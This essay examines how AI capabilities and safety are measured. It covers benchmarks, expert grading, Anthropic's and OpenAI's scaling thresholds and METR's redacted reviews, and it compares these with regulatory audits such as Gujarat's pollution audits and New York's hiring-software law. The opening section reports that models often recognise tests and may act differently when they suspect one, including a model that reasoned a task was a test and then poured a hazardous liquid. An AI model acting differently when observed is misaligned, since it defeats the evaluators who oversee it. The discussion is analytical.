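A school can prepare for an inspector it knows is coming, and AI models can now often tell when they are being tested, even without a warning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and ordinary use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's model family, the newest scored highest.

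This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. Models do sometimes mention tests unprompted, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in about 9% of the records from one alignment test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. It may behave better when it suspects a test, or the most obvious hazards may look most like tests and also be the easiest to refuse. In one case, a model's reasoning identified the task as a simulated test and considered that refusing might be correct. The model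 then concluded that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight models behaved, and another that found it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Uncertainty about how test awareness changes behaviour is already affecting decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

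An expert who reads a model's answers closely may still learn only how the model behaves when it seems to be being tested. This obstacle is new, and it affects benchmarks too.

### Whose expertise counts

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that benchmarks also change who counts as an expert. In most industries, manufacturers, users, regulators and specialists agree on a standard, such as how well a helmet must absorb a blow, before anyone tests products against it. In AI, the tests usually come first, often from the companies that make the models, and officials and executives then talk about them as if they were standards.

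Abdu and Jacobs think this moves authority from specialists in areas such as civil rights and consumer protection to specialists in AI. One of their examples is OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and points to its work on child safety, bias and elections. If a company's own test defines bias, the people who know how to run the test become the authorities on bias. Porter's Army engineers adopted numbers because outsiders distrusted their expertise, whereas AI companies gain authority from numbers in subjects where the companies had little.

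The argument rests mainly on what companies and governments say, so it is better evidence of how they justify their authority than of who makes decisions. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that big firms have often dominated the setting of ordinary standards, and they doubt that making benchmarks more like standards would be enough. They want people with relevant expertise, and people affected by AI systems, to help decide what the tests should measure.

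In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco expect every benchmark to lose its value as developers train models to do well on it. So they want an organisation to keep checking benchmarks for signs of this, such as scores that rise while results in real use don't. Each major set of tests would expire unless someone showed that it still worked, and regulators would keep several measures instead of merging them into one score.

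They compare this to the Hubble Space Telescope, which took blurred pictures because the instrument used to check its mirror was faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. Anthropic's zero bias score was a smaller example of the same problem.

A model doesn't usually learn from a benchmark unless its developer trains on it or on something similar, so Gasser and colleagues overstate how automatic the problem is when they write that models adapt to a test while taking it. Developers can prevent some of the damage by keeping questions private. Expiry dates also make it hard to compare this year's model with last year's, since the test may have changed.

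### Good rankings from bad scores

A good defence of benchmarks is that many people only want to know which model is better. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates this use from deciding whether a model is good enough to release or rely on. Its best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in the same way as the original. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

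A researcher choosing between two training methods could therefore rely on the old test, while a hospital that needed at least 90% accuracy could not. Similarly, an education office could use inflated test scores to decide which school to visit first, if the inflation were equal everywhere. But it would make mistakes if it closed every school scoring below 40.

The ranking of models can also be wrong. Recht's team changed the test photographs, but no company had trained its model on the new ones. If one company trains its model heavily for a test and another doesn't, the first company's model may rank above a better one.

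Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks, defend them on more practical grounds. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says that even a test that models have mastered is useful, because it shows what they can do. He thinks GPQA remained informative for about two years partly because its makers paid experts to write questions and check one another's work. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says people will always want a quick comparison when a new model comes out, and would be much worse off without benchmarks. This seems right, though it is a stronger argument for good benchmarks than for relying on whichever one is available.

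### Keeping experts in the process

In 2025, OpenAI released two benchmarks meant to keep expert judgement without having experts read every answer. For one of them, HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For a message about chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that recommends the ambulance and the drug but doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%.

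A language model checks whether each answer meets the criteria. OpenAI compared its GPT-4.1 grader with physicians on criteria that several physicians had judged. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and did better than the average physician in five of seven areas.

In HealthBench, physicians choose what matters and a formula adds up the points, roughly as Dawes advised in 1979. This keeps much more of the physicians' knowledge than a multiple-choice exam does. But they have to write the criteria in advance, so an answer may lose no points for a mistake that nobody foresaw.

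GDPval uses experts to judge the results as well as to set the tasks. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in each field then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. These graders could consider anything they noticed, including things they would have struggled to list.

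This is slow and expensive, so the researchers also built an automated grader. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement rates don't show how the errors are distributed, so the small gap isn't enough to make the grader a good substitute. Disagreements that come from experts' different tastes largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but a grader's consistent bias toward long answers, for example, would not. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with AI judges tend to agree regardless of subject, which is a reason to worry about this kind of bias, although it doesn't show that GDPval's grader has it.

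GDPval also reports a percentage of wins, which doesn't show whether a losing answer had poor formatting or a fatal legal error. A buyer can find out only if the experts record their reasons and someone reads them. These methods don't fully answer Abdu and Jacobs either, because the physicians and lawyers judged the answers but OpenAI designed the tests.

### Bad organisations or a hard problem

One way to separate organisational failure from the difficulty of measurement is to ask which faults would be easy to fix. Papers could report margins of error. Leaderboards could publish the result of every private test, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Companies could report a model's bias score alongside how often it declined to answer. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, so where it doesn't happen, the likely reasons are haste, habit and the wish to look good.

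Other faults would occur in almost any organisation. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came from research conferences, where university researchers have many of the same problems as companies. Anthropic had good reason to want an accurate bias score and employed one of BBQ's makers, yet its staff still misread the result at first. GDPval's experts disagreed on nearly three comparisons in ten, and different managers would not have brought them into full agreement. Nobody yet knows how to be sure that a model behaves the same way outside a test.

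Most of this can happen without people who care more about the organisation than about its goals. A lab full of idealists would still want to top the leaderboard, if only to attract money for its research. Some people who use the scores also recognise their limits. Koyejo cites interviews by Amelia Hardy and colleagues in which people who worked on products and policy often considered benchmarks inadequate for important decisions but still used them to compare models. Honig found that staff at aid agencies also kept using indicators whose faults they understood.

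A company that doubts a benchmark score can try the model on a small internal project and have its own experts read the results. A regulator often can't run this kind of test before a model reaches the public, and it needs evidence that a developer can't easily dispute. The regulator therefore has the most reason to want a fixed number, even though a developer that knows the number in advance can train its models to reach it.

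## How AI companies apply their own safety thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and several other AI companies have promised to take extra precautions if their models gain certain dangerous abilities. Each company names a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests its new models, and someone decides whether any has crossed it. If one has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model.

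An AI company chooses its own safety threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. This is like an education office letting each school set its own pass mark, grade most of its own exams and decide whether it has failed.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Early versions of Anthropic's policy matched each threshold to a numbered set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold.

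### When models pass every test

A model that fails a fair test probably lacks the ability being tested. Passing shows only that the model is at least that good, so a company whose models pass every test no longer knows how far their abilities exceed what the tests require.

This happened first in biology. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it added the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

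Something similar happened with the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on this one judgement.

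Outside testers ran out of hard tasks too. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what Anthropic told it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

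These organisations therefore moved from simple measures to nuanced ones, the opposite of what people usually infer from the Iron Law. They had little choice, because the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next. But an organisation that wants to protect itself may also prefer a judgement that only insiders can interpret. Anthropic's first attempts at such judgements were weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence, such as internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

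### The policy Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, now calls for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety" rather than specifying in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest extended progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the research.

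Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would raise the yearly gain to 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

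Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether its assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that it adds little to the risk other developers already impose.

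The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Its own plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, detailed records of how it develops AI, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It still promises to delay if it has crossed the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon.

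The company's main argument for the change was that if one developer pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace. It also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

### A figure just under two

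In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

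A threshold loses information just as an inspector's grade does. If the threshold is 2, companies at 1.97 and 2.03 are in almost the same situation, but only the second has to announce that it has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

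METR published that review on 5 November alongside a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's team spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

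The published estimates rely on a combined score from many benchmarks, and they vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

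The uncertainty was too large for any test score to show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of exactly two. METR also had to judge why progress was faster. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Interpreting such figures takes expertise. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this does not prove that the company had doubled its overall progress long ago. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the two numbers can differ so much. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so discovery speeds up by less than their own work does. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing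 power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Ajeya Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about 10, though she considers this very uncertain. A staff poll is loose evidence, but a figure of 12 is compatible with overall progress that has only doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

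### What the public couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could reveal where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but readers had to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed.

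Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a good reason if faster AI research is dangerous. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell whether that is happening without seeing the evidence.

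Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned investors on 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it might soon meet the threshold. In a further filing on 10 November, it explained that it had based its decision on the overall pace of its research and the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that only a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. He points out that both judgements can be true, since one was about a single model and the other about where the research was heading.

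Acting on expected progress makes sense because safeguards are of little use if they arrive after the danger, but it makes the decision harder to check. An outsider could in principle test a current model, but a forecast depends on internal trends and plans, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts, among other things, five days earlier.

The announcement also leaves unclear what Anthropic now has to do. Its policy requires outside review when the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the Risk Report covering that model is heavily redacted. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, a strict reader could argue that this requirement doesn't yet apply.

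A company can keep the nuance without publishing secrets by showing the evidence to people who can check it in private. Anthropic's policy already gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and outside reviewers see nearly everything. But Anthropic pays the employees and selects the reviewers, although the trust has to approve its choices. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena the full study. Legislators would be more independent, but they would need advisers who understood the evidence.

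### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework addresses the same danger but sets different thresholds. A model meets the upper threshold for AI self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist. The threshold is also met if a new generation of models is developed in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. That is a fivefold acceleration, compared with Anthropic's twofold. A model meets a lower threshold if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

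OpenAI planned to run automated tests often and follow them with slower expert investigations where needed, so a score could prompt a judgement without replacing it. An internal safety group would then make a recommendation, and the company's leaders would decide. Above the upper threshold, OpenAI promised to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is firmer than Anthropic's current one, but it takes effect much later. On METR's figures, a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of a fivefold acceleration.

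At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives whose business depends on the models make the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its own policy for a similar reason.

### Loyalty to Anthropic

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, has applied the Iron Law to Anthropic. The commenter fears that staff loyal to the company will come to outweigh staff loyal to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on the intentions and values of the people it serves. To address this, the commenter proposes a contingency plan with a formal trigger.

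The fear is reasonable for any company that is growing quickly and about to sell shares, but it doesn't fit the usual selection argument very well. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share will give the founders control over most of the company's decisions for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So careerists can't displace the founders by winning promotions. But the founders themselves may change, as Michels thought socialist leaders did once they had an organisation to run.

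A formal trigger would help only if the people it restrained couldn't remove it. Anthropic's promise to pause was a formal trigger, and the company dropped it before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive. A new trigger would also have to be either simple or open to interpretation. Suppose the trigger were the resignation of a fifth of the safety team within a year. Anyone could count the resignations, but the company could redraw the boundaries of the team, and people might be leaving for better pay. If the trigger were instead "a serious loss of commitment to safety", someone would have to judge when that had happened, and their judgment could depend heavily on who employed them.

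The change to the pause promise fits the Iron Law, since the organisation removed a rule that threatened its survival. It fits honest reasoning equally well, because someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe might conclude that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive was behind the change, just as it is hard to tell whether a charity leader raises funds for the cause or for the organisation.

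The November announcement isn't clear evidence of candour either. Mowshowitz describes AI that speeds up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so some investors may have read the news as a sign of success, even though admitting to a dangerous threshold seems to go against a company's interests.

### Whether evaluators serve the companies

Some critics think the organisations that test AI models now serve the companies they were meant to check. Their main worry is that the testers depend on those companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it accepted free use of the company's models. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have provided similar access. Evaluators have much less to report without access, so even unpaid ones have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

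The terms of METR's work in 2026 give the critics some support. Anthropic could edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed a separate review that METR published in October. During the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, had a colleague review that person's work, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

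METR's defenders can point out that it publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and that Anthropic let it see far more a few months later. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November study but thought them worth accepting if the alternative was no study. He also observes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, so it seems to have changed its mind because of what it saw.

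The defence is convincing about METR's honesty, but evaluators still depend on companies, because a company can choose which evaluators to admit and the public never reads reports from those it turns away. Even an honest evaluator can serve a company's purposes, since the mere existence of a careful study may reassure people more than it should when most of the evidence is missing.

### Telling loyalty from honest disagreement

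People who share a goal can still disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Let p be the probability that it has, M the harm if it wrongly denies this, and F the harm of a false alarm. Announcing the crossing is the better choice if

pM > (1 − p)F

METR's main estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) implies very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. At those odds, the company should make the announcement only if a missed crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. One honest person might think it ten times as bad, while another might worry that false alarms would make everyone ignore the next warning. Someone devoted to the company would also count its lost sales in F, the harm from a false alarm, and so would demand stronger evidence before announcing.

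The final decision looks the same in each case, but a company could distinguish the motives by asking staff to estimate p separately. It could give them figures from an unnamed developer and ask how likely it was that the developer had crossed the line. If they thought 1.97 probably counted as a crossing for a competitor but not for Anthropic, loyalty would be the most likely explanation. It would also suggest loyalty if their estimates of p fell as a release date approached, with no new evidence.

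The direction of errors can also help show whether a company's summaries are biased. In August, Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private analysis, which could easily have been an accident of summarizing. But if honest summaries are equally likely to err either way, five in a row would err towards reassurance by chance only about once in 32 times. To check for such a pattern, someone would have to repeat METR's one comparison of the public and private versions over several years.

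The most direct test of the Iron Law would be to track the careers of people who raise objections. Under its policy, Anthropic sends internal criticism of each Risk Report to the chief executive along with the report, so it should have a dated record of who objected and when. It would count against the law if those people were later promoted as often as colleagues with similar records, and in its favour if their careers stalled or they left. A similar test for evaluators would require a public list of every request for access, including those that companies refused, to show whether harsh reviewers are invited back.

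## How regulatory compliance turns legal aims into checklists

A legislature that wants to stop employers from discriminating can ban discrimination, or it can require employers to calculate a figure every year and publish it. The ban is closer to the goal, but employers can't be sure what it requires, and a court may need weeks of evidence to decide whether one of them broke it. Compliance with the publishing requirement is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the figure is on a website.

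Many laws set out a broad duty that in practice becomes a list of documents. This is partly because of cost, but regulated companies also decide much of what a duty means, and they often choose and pay the people who check on them.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" a rule and "drive with reasonable care" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Kaplow (1992) explains that officials work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or an agency works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for judges and for people trying to find out what they may do.

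Suppose a city wants safe school laboratories. Detailed rules would cost £200,000 to research and write, and then £100 per laboratory to check. A requirement that laboratories be "reasonably safe" would cost only £20,000 to write, but each check would need an expert and cost £1,000. Either approach would cost £220,000 for 200 laboratories. Above that number the detailed rules are cheaper, so a city with 400 laboratories should write them, but a city with only three should use the general requirement and pay for expert checks.

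Rules can also change behaviour more than vague standards such as "reasonably safe". A head teacher can read a rule herself, but she may just guess what a standard requires if finding out means paying a lawyer.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. Tax codes consist largely of rules but are complex, and a standard can be simple if the judge considers only one or two facts. A city could therefore in principle write a nuanced rule, with different requirements for chemistry, woodwork and poorly ventilated rooms. But someone would have to anticipate all these cases, and teachers would have to read the result. Most rules leave out distinctions that their writers would have liked to make. For example, a limit of 30 miles an hour is too low for some roads when they are empty and too high for the same roads in fog.

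Standards leave room for argument. If the law requires only reasonable safety measures, a company can exaggerate what a measure would cost, because it usually knows the cost better than its regulator does.

### From a duty to a file

Companies that don't know what a legal standard requires look for something they could show a judge. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as the safe way to comply.

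Judges then began to mention the procedures, later treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues found that this deference grew in federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this deference explicit. It held that an employer could defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

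Edelman's account extends Pournelle's claim about who writes the rules. The people who run an organisation write its internal procedures, and if judges accept those procedures as compliance, those people have in effect written part of the law too. They may have done so while caring a great deal about equality, which is presumably why many equal opportunity officers took the job.

Some of the procedures worked. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that more women and black employees became managers where employers made particular people responsible for diversity, while diversity training had little effect. Symbolic compliance, where a procedure exists mainly to be shown to outsiders, is a problem because a judge who only asks whether an employer has a programme will give it the same credit as one that works.

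In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, although auditors often couldn't observe what they were supposed to be checking. An auditor with three days in a hospital can't tell whether it treats patients well, so she checks whether it has a system for monitoring treatment and whether staff have filled in the forms. The hospital then has a reason to build whatever system leaves the best records.

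Each step from a legal aim to a checklist can be sensible. Suppose the law requires schools to keep pupils safe on trips. The education office asks every school for a safety policy. In their policies, schools promise a risk assessment before each trip, and the auditor checks that each trip has a form. A school can pass this audit after sending thirty children to a river with two adults who can't swim, because the form records only how many adults went.

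Power thought an organisation might keep the audit away from its real work by having a few people produce the paperwork, or the audit might gradually change the work itself. O'Neill and Nguyen disagree along much the same lines about what experts do under surveillance. But Power's book argues mostly from British examples, and it doesn't measure how often either outcome occurs or how often audits find something that needed fixing.

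### When the factory pays its auditor

An audit can also fail when it measures the right thing. The Indian state of Gujarat, whose inspectors did better than random selection at finding the worst polluters, also makes many plants hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The High Court set up this system in 1996 with sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for cheating, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

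Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants in the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
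| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the readings | None | Independent engineers repeated 20% of them |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Under the old system, an auditor who did the whole job would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many probably skipped some of the tests. The new fee gave auditors a profit of about 5,000 rupees on a full audit.

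Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19% belonged, much as English ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals at eight minutes. Across all pollutants, 29% of reports falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

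The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

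Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though they found some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The new reports were still imperfect, bunching a little below the limit.

A pollution reading is about as simple as a regulatory measure can be, yet in Gujarat it was nearly worthless while the plant employed the person who took it. Regulators who replace expert judgement with a number still have to trust whoever measures it. The remedy was to end the auditors' financial dependence on the plants. They went on measuring the same pollutants, so the metric itself became no more nuanced. The same worry applies to AI companies that choose their own evaluators.

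### A ratio for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain kinds of automated hiring software only if an independent auditor they hire has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the numerical results and tell applicants about the software.

The main result is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. Suppose a program advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women to an interview. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio for women is 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so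 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the program, although other discrimination laws still apply.

A low ratio is a useful warning, but it doesn't show the cause. The program may mark down people who have taken a career break, or more of the men may have had the relevant licence. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If the program passes 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but passing one more woman would have made it 1.

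A ratio of 1 can be just as misleading. Suppose half of 100 male applicants and half of 100 female applicants would do the job well. The program picks the 50 men who would do well, then picks 50 women at random, of whom about 25 would do well. The ratio is 1, although the program has turned away about 25 capable women and no capable men.

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that officials look at patterns of error like this one. They argue that a company could publish its error rates for each group and show its code only to regulators, which would answer many objections about trade secrets. Publishing error rates would expose the program that picks women at random, but only if someone knew how the rejected women would have performed, which employers rarely find out.

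Some programs score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above it, the ratio of those shares is 1. But if an employer interviews only the top 20, they might be 15 men and 5 women, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same program. Suppose each of two employers has 100 male and 100 female applicants. One passes 30 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.67, while the other passes 30 of each. Together they pass 30% of the men and 25% of the women, so the pooled ratio is 0.83. The first employer can post that figure on its website.

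The law requires audits to check only for race and sex, not age or disability. It was also written before employers could hand much of the process to AI agents. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that current audits don't examine whether an agent asks some groups for extra evidence before it decides. An applicant who gives up after repeated requests for documents may never be counted as rejected.

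### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, the auditor had to leave out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown.

Suppose a program passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but the auditor has left out another 50 people of unknown sex. If they were all women whom the program rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women whom it passed, the ratio would be about 1.27. Using this method on the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure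 fell to 28%.

Some audits used little or no data from real applicants. The law allows invented test data if an employer has too little of its own. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Even this simple measure depended on the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

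Companies still drew broad conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't influenced by any biases. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", in some cases without knowing the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Who has to publish, and who checks

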